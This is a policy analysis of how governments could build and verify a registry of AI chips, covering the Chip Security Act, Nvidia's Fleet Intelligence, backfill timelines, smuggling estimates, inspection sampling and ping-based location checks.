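The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism can be a procedure outside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, lists two other options: statements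 from companies and location signals, in which a server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The department would choose which methods to accept, and each chip would need only one.

What the government learns depends on which method is used. An auditor who reads each device key at a site could fill in several registry fields in one visit. A company might instead provide one sentence a year stating that it still has all its chips. A location signal shows roughly where a particular chip is, but not who owns it.

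The bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 was stricter. It gave the department 180 days, half as long, and required mechanisms that verify a chip's location. The newer March text requires only that mechanisms reliably verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". A method that proves a chip is not in China could meet that requirement without showing whether the chip is in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur. That may be enough for export enforcement, but a registry needs to record which building the chip is in.

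The May 2025 bill would also have allowed the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each, and to make licence holders supply the information. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering. If the final law includes the record-keeping power, BIS could begin a registry of exported chips without asking Congress again. But the Commerce Department would not have to use the power, and it might not, since it already struggles to inspect exports.

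Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips out beforehand, or borrow some to fill the gaps. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the quoted definition still allows the department to demand surprise visits. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long. That deadline is a maximum, and the bill requires the department to use techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so officials would not need to wait for a new generation of chips.

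In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the conversation, so this remains Foster's account. But some of the bill's methods, such as counting servers in a room, are plainly feasible.

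The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

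House Republicans then published the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes two chip provisions in it, a cap on shipments to China and a ban on licences to export the most advanced chips to companies from countries of concern. The summary is short and does not mention location checks. The political agreement suggests that the Chip Security Act will become law, but on 9 December the defence bill still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature. If it passes before the new year, the one-year deadline will fall in December 2027. Chips already abroad when the requirement starts may not be covered until someone moves or resells them.

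### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already collects some of this information through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it announced in December 2025. Customers install a small program on their servers, and it sends readings such as each GPU's power use, workload, memory traffic, errors and software settings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. The dashboard groups machines by site, so a company with data centres in several countries can see which one has chips that are overheating or idle.

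Nvidia designed the service for maintenance, but the same readings could help a registry. Daily reports show that a chip is switched on, and if they stop, the last one shows when contact was lost. Newsroom America notes that the service could also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by the end of 2025. It would cover 0.5 percent of that total if every monitored GPU were an H100, or 1.25 percent if all were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, with each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Both figures overstate the service's share of the current stock, which has grown during 2026.

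Fleet Intelligence's coverage should rise. It began as an optional service, but cloud providers outside the United States, the companies that worry export officials most, have had to use it since 30 November 2026. Aivres shipped about $3 billion of Blackwell servers to Southeast Asia. At roughly $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, those servers would contain 60,000 to 75,000 chips. Adding that one exporter's customers could increase Fleet Intelligence's coverage by more than half.

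The requirement still doesn't cover a foreign company that runs chips only for itself, or any cloud provider's chips that are in boxes. Since honest providers would install the program and smugglers would not, a lack of reports from a large buyer's machines could point to smuggling, but only if someone compares the list of buyers with the list of machines that report. Nvidia can make that comparison for its direct customers. For servers sold through other companies, it would also need the resellers' records.

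Nvidia holds the data rather than BIS, so a government that wanted to use the readings would have to persuade Nvidia or pass a law. Nvidia has mixed interests. It benefits if customers trust its products and regulators see it cooperating, but it also earns revenue from chips that are later diverted.

### Notices, permits and energy reports

The simplest way to follow a chip after export is to make the companies involved report each sale. In its 2025 work on smuggling, CNAS proposed requiring companies to notify the US government when controlled chips change hands. The BIS rule requires a licence only for certain countries and customers, whereas a notice could apply to an ordinary sale between two companies in Germany.

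Notices would supply the dated transfers that other records mostly lack, and they would work best if they identified each chip. If a company buys 1,000 H100s and later gives notice that it has sold 400, BIS knows that 600 should remain, but not which ones. If a smuggled H100 then turned up, an investigator could not tell whether it came from the 400 or the 600. If the notices identified each chip, the investigator could look up the last buyer immediately. Notices would still face the difficulty Cheng identified, that there was no American precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them.

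Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, including chips that only change ships there. The permits give the Malaysian government a record of chips leaving, which the US government could compare with its own record of chips entering the country. The difference should be the number still in Malaysia.

The comparison works only for exporters who apply for a permit. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully. The chips might have left without a permit application, so permit records might not show their export. If the government had kept a current list of chips inside the country, the ministry could have started by visiting Speedmatrix's last recorded site.

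The European Union has no chip registry, but its energy-efficiency rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year to a European database. They report each data centre's owner, operator and location, along with figures such as energy and water use. By Scher and Thiergart's rule of thumb, 500 kilowatts is enough for about 500 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to include most sites that matter. The database would give an inspector a list of buildings to visit but would not show which ones held AI chips. A future European registry could start from this database and add questions about the hardware.

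No public Chinese rule appears to require owners to register individual AI chips. The government could have unpublished lists of chips, since state-backed companies build many of the country's data centres. It would have little reason to publish one, because American officials could use it to learn which smuggled chips had arrived and who was using them.

### Which fields are still empty

The table compares these records with the eight fields of a full registry. A blank cell means the record does not clearly supply that field.

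| Record | Chip identity | Model | Legal owner | Beneficial owner | Operator | Site | Status | Dated transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' own records | Yes | Yes | First buyer | | | | | First sale |
| BIS licences | | Yes | Buyer | Partly | End user | Planned | | Planned |
| Customer checks for BIS | | | | Chinese control | | | | |
| Chip Security Act, if passed | Depends on method | | | | | Diverted or not | Depends on method | |
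| Fleet Intelligence | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | Approximate | While switched on | |
| CNAS notices, if adopted | | | New holder | | | | | Yes |
| Malaysian permits | | Yes | | | | | | Departures |
| EU energy reports | | | | | Yes | Yes | | |

Every column has at least one entry, but a government would find it hard to combine the records into a registry, mainly because they describe different things. BIS licenses a quantity of servers, Nvidia monitors individual GPUs, and the European database lists buildings. Matching them requires a common identifier, and only the designers and Fleet Intelligence clearly have one. If BIS made exporters attach a file of chip identities to each licence or report, it could connect its records to Nvidia's with little extra work, because the server maker already knows which chips it installed.

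These records contain almost no information about scrapped chips. A chip that stops reporting to Fleet Intelligence may have broken, been put in storage or been moved to Shenzhen. Recyclers don't have to confirm for any of these records that they destroyed a chip.

Fleet Intelligence also covers only Nvidia's products. When Google installs its own chips in its American data centres, it neither sells nor exports them. Google surely keeps an inventory of them, but no American rule described here requires it to share that inventory.

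Most chips in the United States also leave few government records, whoever made them. Export rules don't apply to a sale from a Californian server maker to a data centre in Texas, the Chip Security Act covers chips that go abroad, and only foreign providers are required to use Fleet Intelligence. The Biden administration came closest to filling this gap in its 2023 order on AI, since revoked, when it asked companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. Governments therefore have some of their sparsest records on the holders with the most chips, and this is the largest gap for verifying a limit on AI training.

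The defence bill might produce a partial count of domestic chips as a by-product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions in January on licences to sell certain chips to China. The bill would limit shipments of the chips it covers to half the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States, according to RIA Novosti. Applying that limit would require a count of the chips that American customers received for domestic use. Sales invoices would give the wrong count. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic, so the 300 servers that RiCloud agreed to lease to a Taiwanese whisky importer could raise the number of chips that Nvidia may sell to China.

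## How long a registry would take to build

Governments could have a partial chip registry running within months, and could list most of the world's AI computing power in about a year. Finding the remaining chips could take several more years, and governments would probably never find them all. To build the registry, they would need to get the legal power to demand reports, build a system to receive them, register new chips, and add chips that companies sold before registration began (backfill).

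### The published estimates

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and put in place more than 30 measures for locating AI chips. They thought a registry of owners and locations would take less than a year. Ping-based location tracking, which times a chip's replies to a server, would take two to four years. Tamper-evident chips, which show whether somebody has interfered with them, would take one to five years. This range is wide because it covers cameras and seals as well as new chip designs.

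All of these figures assume very strong political support, similar to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. With that much support, research and engineering take most of the time, and a registry needs little of either. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic". They made the estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them.

A registry built in "less than a year" could still be incomplete. Scher and Thiergart expected a difficult start because millions of AI chips already existed and, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. They hoped that laws, political will and the small number of chipmakers would help governments find "a significant fraction" of these chips.

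The longer estimates may be too pessimistic for some purposes. Scher and Thiergart wanted methods that could withstand a national government with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend, but an export agency looking for smugglers can accept weaker security. Two years after Scher and Thiergart published their estimate of two to four years, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can already indicate which country a chip is in.

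The estimate of under a year leaves out the time it takes governments to agree to a registry. Though engineering has not been the obstacle to the registry itself, no government has a full one three years after Fist and Grunewald proposed a cheap pilot in 2023.

### Legal authority

The quickest legal route covers only exported chips. BIS could require notices of exports and ownership transfers under its existing powers, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It could make companies comply at once by issuing an interim final rule, as it did in November 2026. Writing the rule would probably take three months to a year. BIS took a year to revise its October 2022 chip controls, though those were far more complicated than a notice requirement.

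Domestic chips are harder to register. The Biden administration's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports on large computing clusters. Ansari sees the order as proof that governments can administer this kind of reporting, although nobody tested whether companies would report honestly. To make the reporting permanent, BIS proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later. A president can therefore get one set of reports in about three months, though a successor can end the reporting immediately.

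A law would last longer but take longer to pass. Even a popular bill can take more than a year to get through one chamber. In April 2025, senators introduced a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, and the Senate passed it unanimously thirteen months later, in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The Chip Security Act has been before Congress since May 2025, and would allow another year for the rules.

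The Corporate Transparency Act is a useful precedent because it created a new federal register of companies' beneficial owners. It became law on 1 January 2021. The Treasury had one year to write the reporting rule and took 21 months. Companies began to report in January 2024, three years after the law passed, and those formed before then had until the end of that year. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, which were nearly all of those the law covered.

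A chip registry should be easier to build than the Treasury's, because a few designers and cloud companies hold most of the information, while the Treasury had to reach tens of millions of small businesses. Judging by the precedents, a permanent domestic registry would still probably take two to four years, including the time in Congress. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under a year fits the precedents only for exported chips or a temporary emergency order.

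### The reporting system

The system that receives the reports could take three months to a year to build, and officials could do this while they write the rules. The number of entries would be manageable, since American states already keep records of over 250 million vehicles. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You and a colleague at Epoch AI. At that rate, Google's chips alone would add more than three million entries a year.

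The slower work is getting chip designers, server makers and owners to use one format for chip identities. The registry would also have to check who is filing each report, and it would need good security because its records would show thieves where to find $40,000 chips. Nvidia took just under a year to go from announcing Fleet Intelligence to requiring foreign cloud providers to use it, which gives some idea of the time required. Nvidia had to cover only its own chips, but its service also had to run on customers' machines and send continuous readings, which a basic registry would not have to do.

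A more ambitious system would also follow shipments. Harithas proposes in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that the US government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved shipping companies, named when the chips are sold. Digital waybills would replace paper documents that smugglers can forge, and shippers would tell BIS if a consignment failed to arrive on time. The system would track chips on the way from the factory to the data centre, a journey during which they often disappear. It would probably take longer to build than the registry, because BIS would have to vet the distributors and shippers first.

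### Registering new chips

Once a rule is in force, registering new chips could begin within one to three months. The four American designers that supply nearly all new computing power already have records of which chips they make. They would have to send those records to the registry and keep doing so.

The share of the world's computing power that this covers depends on how fast the total grows. Suppose the total is S on the day registration starts and doubles every D months. Suppose also that no chips retire and that the registry lists every new chip but none of the old ones. After t months:

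Total computing power = S × 2^(t/D)

Unregistered computing power = S

Registered share = 1 − S ÷ (S × 2^(t/D)) = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

If the total doubles every nine months, the registered share is 50 percent after nine months, about 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two.

The nine-month figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by Josh You and a colleague at Epoch AI. It measures quarterly sales, but the formula uses the growth of the total stock. According to Epoch AI, sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. The stock grew faster in 2025, tripling to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the stock tripled every year, it would double every 7.6 months, and the registry would cover 67 percent of it after one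 year and 89 percent after two.

Adding up sales is a better method. If the stock tripled to 20 million during 2025, companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If they sold 2.5 times as many in 2026, or 33 million, the stock would reach about 53 million. That would be 2.7 times the stock a year earlier, close to the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The calculation also implies sales of about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped were equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 22 percent of those sales, the same as Google's share in the last quarter of 2025.

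The following table shows the registered share if registration starts in January 2027 with 53 million H100-equivalents unregistered.

| Growth in yearly sales after 2026 | Registered after one year | Registered after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year, as since 2024 | 61% | 85% |
| 1.5 times a year | 48% | 70% |
| No growth | 38% | 56% |

The first row nearly matches the simple formula because stock and sales grow at similar rates after a few years of steady growth. The lower rows are also possible. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that this spending may not keep growing rapidly after 2026.

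Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but the registered share would not change if all of them were too high by the same factor. Retirements would raise the share, because the oldest chips are the unregistered ones.

However, even at 85 percent coverage, the registry would omit the same 53 million H100-equivalents as on its first day. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so the unregistered chips could support 21 runs of that size. Coverage of 85 percent may be enough for an agency watching the market, but an inspector who has to rule out a secret training run needs to know about the remaining chips.

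Delay also greatly increases the number of chips sold before the registry starts. If sales keep growing at the current rate, companies will sell about 32 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2027, more than in all the years up to the end of 2025. A registry that started in July 2027 instead of January would have to record 86 million H100-equivalents already sold.

Requiring owners to register chips before first use could reduce the gap from the start, because the registry would also cover chips that left the factory shortly before it opened but were not yet in use. New chips spend time in storage before they are installed. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Because of such delays, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by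 the end of 2025 were in operation.

The same arithmetic applies to any new security feature built into chips. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters that count a chip's calculations would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. Growth in computing power wouldn't shorten development, but it would help the feature spread faster. With computing power doubling every nine months, chips with the new feature would provide 84 percent of total computing power two years after launch and 97.5 percent after four.

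### Backfilling the chips already sold

The largest cloud companies are the easiest place to start. If the five largest owners still have the 71 percent share that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, they own about 38 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents. Ansari explains that cloud companies already record their hardware, the types of AI chip they assign to customers and the hours of use, because billing and maintenance require it. They could probably export a list of chips in one to three months and complete it in three to six months by checking storerooms and repair depots.

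Inspectors could check a large part of the registry by visiting relatively few buildings. By September 2026, a public database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites.

Adding these five companies would raise the registry's starting coverage to 71 percent, with 15 million H100-equivalents still missing. If sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, coverage would reach 89 percent after one year and over 95 percent after two. Anyone short of time should therefore ask these five companies for their inventories before asking universities and small firms.

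Registering those smaller holders would take perhaps one to two years. Officials could begin with the customer lists of Nvidia and the server makers, then ask each buyer whether it still had the chips. Some buyers will have sold them, gone bankrupt or given them to a subsidiary. The Corporate Transparency Act gave existing companies a year to file, which is a reasonable guide to how long willing owners would need. Nvidia could encourage the others by limiting warranty repairs to registered chips.

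Location also matters, because American law reaches some owners more easily than others. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, with the rest spread over many countries. BIS can ask foreign holders to report resales of American chips, but it would need help from their governments to find a company that ignored the request.

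### Smuggled chips

Chips smuggled into China are the hardest to add to the registry. Selling them within China is legal, so their owners might not hide them from other Chinese companies, but the owners have no reason to report them to an American agency.

The figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips that Tavenner cites for 2024 and 2025 probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central estimate is 466,000, with a 90 percent interval of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Many of the chips are faster than an H100, so the central estimate of their computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

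Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it looked at chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains. The cases in indictments and press investigations added up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

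Epoch AI based its second estimate on the grey market inside China, where journalists in 2024 had found between 70 and 100 sellers. It multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for how many chips each sold in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but both are very uncertain. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists discover a quarter of the diverted computing power, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Averaging the two estimates also made the final interval narrower than either original interval. Other researchers reached similar totals, but this agreement is weak evidence because the estimates rely on some of the same data. The newsletter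 ChinaTalk built its estimate on an earlier one by CNAS, and Epoch AI's grey-market calculation uses parts of the same CNAS model.

Two of the known cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged computing power. One is the alleged scheme with the replica servers, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found Megaspeed equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs in the data centres it checked. The other 50,000 may be in China, or some may be in storage elsewhere. With a registry, investigators would at least know which chips were missing.

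Smuggled chips made up only about 3 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so a registry that left them out would still cover nearly all of the total. But those chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is about as much as SpaceXAI had at the time and perhaps a third of China's total. A treaty inspector could not ignore that much computing power if one organisation controlled it.

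Public documents can help find individual chips. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts. Kondi also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips.

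That makes roughly 500 chips, or 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total, since they cover only six months of government records and only the chips those records name. The findings are still useful to a registry because they sometimes reveal a chip's final owner, which a U.S. indictment may not.

Paying informants could uncover more. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days. CNAS estimated that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a fine of more than $200 million, so a single informant might receive $20 million to $60 million. That much money could persuade a warehouse worker who moved the labels, or an accountant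 who paid the front company, to come forward.

The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS calculated from the size of the rewards that their information contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. Chip smuggling cases may bring in less money, because the government has to collect a fine before it can pay a reward, and many smugglers use foreign shell companies with few assets. The bill also covers only export violations, so Congress would have to extend it before it could reward someone for reporting that a company in Texas had failed to register its chips.

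### Chinese-made chips

An American-led registry could eventually include most Nvidia chips outside China, but it could not register Chinese-made chips at the factory. Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, has no reason to send its production records to the US government.

For a while, a registry might have recorded some of the parts in Huawei's AI chips. Huawei depended on a stock of dies from TSMC to keep up production in 2024 and 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. TSMC could have reported those dies, though under the names of the front companies that allegedly ordered them. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, to have enough capacity to replace it. Once SMIC makes the dies and a Chinese firm packages them, no company in the chain has to answer to the United States or its allies.

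The gap is small so far. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia.

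Even a small share of the world's AI chips could matter to an agreement between the United States and China. Huawei supplied about 3 percent of new computing power at the end of 2025. If Chinese-made chips were 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2027, they would amount to about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than the projected size of the largest training run.

China would have to register the chips it makes and let other countries check. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start monitoring chip factories within a year, using cameras, staff interviews and stock checks, if China agreed. Without an agreement, other governments could only estimate production, for instance from the number of advanced lithography machines in the country. They could register the Ascend chips that Huawei exports on arrival, but not the ones that stay in China.

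### What a crisis could speed up

If governments decided after a serious incident that they needed a registry immediately, money and political pressure would shorten some steps much more than others. In the table, only the range for tamper-evident chips is a published estimate. The other times are rough inferences from the precedents and company records described above.

| Step | Normal pace | In a crisis | What limits the speed |
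|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over exported chips | 3–12 months | Weeks | Writing the rule |
| Legal power over domestic chips | 2–4 years | About 3 months, for temporary reports | Congress |
| Reporting system | 3–12 months | Weeks, for a basic version | Common formats and security |
| New chips from American designers | 1–3 months after the rule starts | Weeks | Matching production records |
| Backfill from the five largest owners | 3–6 months | 1–2 months | Checking stock that is not in use |
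| Backfill from small holders | 1–2 years | 6–12 months | Finding the current owners |
| Smuggled chips | Many years, never complete | Not much faster | Investigations abroad |
| Chinese-made chips | No date without an agreement | No date without an agreement | China's consent |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | Not much faster, if they need new designs | Design, testing and production |

In an emergency, officials could start with spreadsheets from four chip designers and five cloud companies. Within about three months, they might have a list covering roughly 70 percent of existing computing power and almost all new American-designed chips. The list would contain mistakes, and officials would have checked few entries in person, but they would know where most of the chips were supposed to be.

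New hardware is much harder to rush. Engineers have to design and test it, factories have to make it, and rival governments have to satisfy themselves that it has no backdoor. Scher and Thiergart suggest saving time by adding a small secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips. They estimate that these would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But inspectors can fit the case only to chips they have already found, so this too depends on backfill.

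A crisis could also make backfill harder. An owner who expects the government to limit or confiscate chips has a reason to sell them abroad, move them to another company or say that they broke. The same owner might have registered them without much thought a year earlier, when registration only meant filling out a form.

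## Checking that the records match the chips

An owner's report that 200 chips have broken doesn't show whether they went to a recycler or to Shenzhen. Many wrong entries will be honest mistakes, such as a repair depot forgetting to report a swap. Others will be deliberate, and a dishonest buyer can file reports that match an honest seller's. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A seller could have truthfully recorded a sale to India, and the pharmaceutical company could have confirmed it.

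Somebody has to compare the registry's entries with the actual chips. An inspector can visit the site where the chips are recorded, or a server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Both checks depend on the registry, because the checker has to know which chips should be where.

### Inspecting a site

An inspection should test the list in both directions, looking for listed chips that are missing and for chips in the building that nobody listed. It could go like this:

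1. The inspector saves a copy of the site's entries before announcing the visit, so that the owner cannot correct them afterwards.
2. A computer picks a random sample of chips from the list.
3. Staff lead the inspector to each sampled chip. The inspector connects directly to its server and has the chip sign a fresh random number with its device key.
4. The inspector compares the key, server and rack with the entry.
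5. The inspector picks other chips at random from the racks and looks them up in the registry.
6. In the storeroom, the inspector opens a random sample of boxes and powers up the servers inside so that their chips can sign too.
7. If a chip is missing or unlisted and the owner cannot explain why, the inspector checks the whole site.

The fifth step matters most to someone looking for a secret training run, because a company could keep every registered chip in place and run thousands of unregistered ones beside them.

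If each check took five minutes, two inspectors could test 300 chips in about a day and a half. Travel to the site could easily take longer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but so costly that BIS should save them for high-risk exports. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would fully close the agency's resource gap.

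Avellar suggests that exporters or independent auditors could do some of the inspecting. BIS would accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. Nvidia has started to take on part of the work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that the company will send inspectors to overseas cloud providers. These inspectors should know the hardware well, but they will be inspecting their employer's customers.

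### How many chips to check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose that a share p of the listed chips is missing and the inspector checks n of them. The chance that every sampled chip is in place, so that the inspector notices nothing, is:

Chance of finding no gap = (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing and the inspector wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap, then:

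0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The inspector must check 299 chips, and the size of the site makes little difference. Checking that many is enough for a site with 100,000 chips. At a site with 2,304 chips, like the Indonesian installation, the inspector would still need to check about 280.

| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chips missing at a site of 100,000 |
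|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

Inspectors can easily find large gaps between the records and the chips by checking a small random sample. Roughly 37 percent of the GPUs that Megaspeed imported were not in the data centres that Nvidia checked. An inspector with a list of the imported GPUs who asked to see seven at random would have had a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that was not there.

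Small thefts are much harder to detect. If 100 chips, worth $4 million at $40,000 each, are missing from a site of 100,000, a sample of 299 will find nothing 74 percent of the time. Ten inspections of that size would raise the chance of finding a gap to 95 percent, but the smuggler would have plenty of time between inspections.

Inspectors also have to spread the sample across many servers, because thieves usually take whole servers. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, an inspector has to visit 299 servers and test one chip in each to have a 95 percent chance of including a missing server. Testing all eight chips in each of 38 servers would be quicker and would cover 304 chips, but the chance would be only 32 percent.

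### How much warning to give

Random sampling is less effective if the owner has time to prepare. Device keys make it harder to prepare a deception but don't prevent it. To fool an inspector who reads only labels, an owner can borrow similar chips or build replicas, as the smugglers in the $2.5 billion server case allegedly did. An inspector who tests device keys would detect borrowed chips, so the owner would have to bring back the originals before the inspection.

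Inspectors should therefore give less notice than it takes to return the chips. With two weeks' notice, a smuggler might be able to fly servers from Shenzhen back to Malaysia. Two hours would be too short for that, but an owner could still move chips between neighbouring buildings. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting all of an owner's nearby sites at once.

Rehman points out that nuclear inspections already work this way. The owner and the inspecting agency could agree on the right of entry and the inspectors' names when the chips are sold, leaving only the date open. This would address the main objection to surprise visits, which is that data centres have strict security and cannot let strangers walk in.

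The sample should stay secret until the inspector is inside. If the owner of 100,000 chips learns the day before which 299 the inspector will test, the owner can pass the inspection with only those 299 present.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification works out how far away a chip could be from the time it takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The measured time covers the journey in both directions, so:

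Greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms

A 10 ms round trip means that the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The full check has six steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
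3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
4. It repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply, because network traffic can only slow a signal down.
5. It converts that time into a distance, which gives a circle on the map that must contain the chip.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the registry checks whether the listed site lies inside the area where all the circles overlap.

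Suppose the registry lists a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia. If a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 3 ms, the chip must be within 300 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

Extra landmarks narrow the area where a chip could be. If a chip answers one landmark in 3 ms, it is within 300 km of that landmark, an area of about 283,000 square km. If it answers three landmarks in 3 ms each, and they form a triangle with 300 km sides, the first two circles overlap in an area of 111,000 square km, and the third reduces this to 63,000, about the size of Latvia. A single landmark close to the chip narrows the area more than all three, because a chip that answers in 0.3 ms is within 30 km, an area of 2,800 square km.

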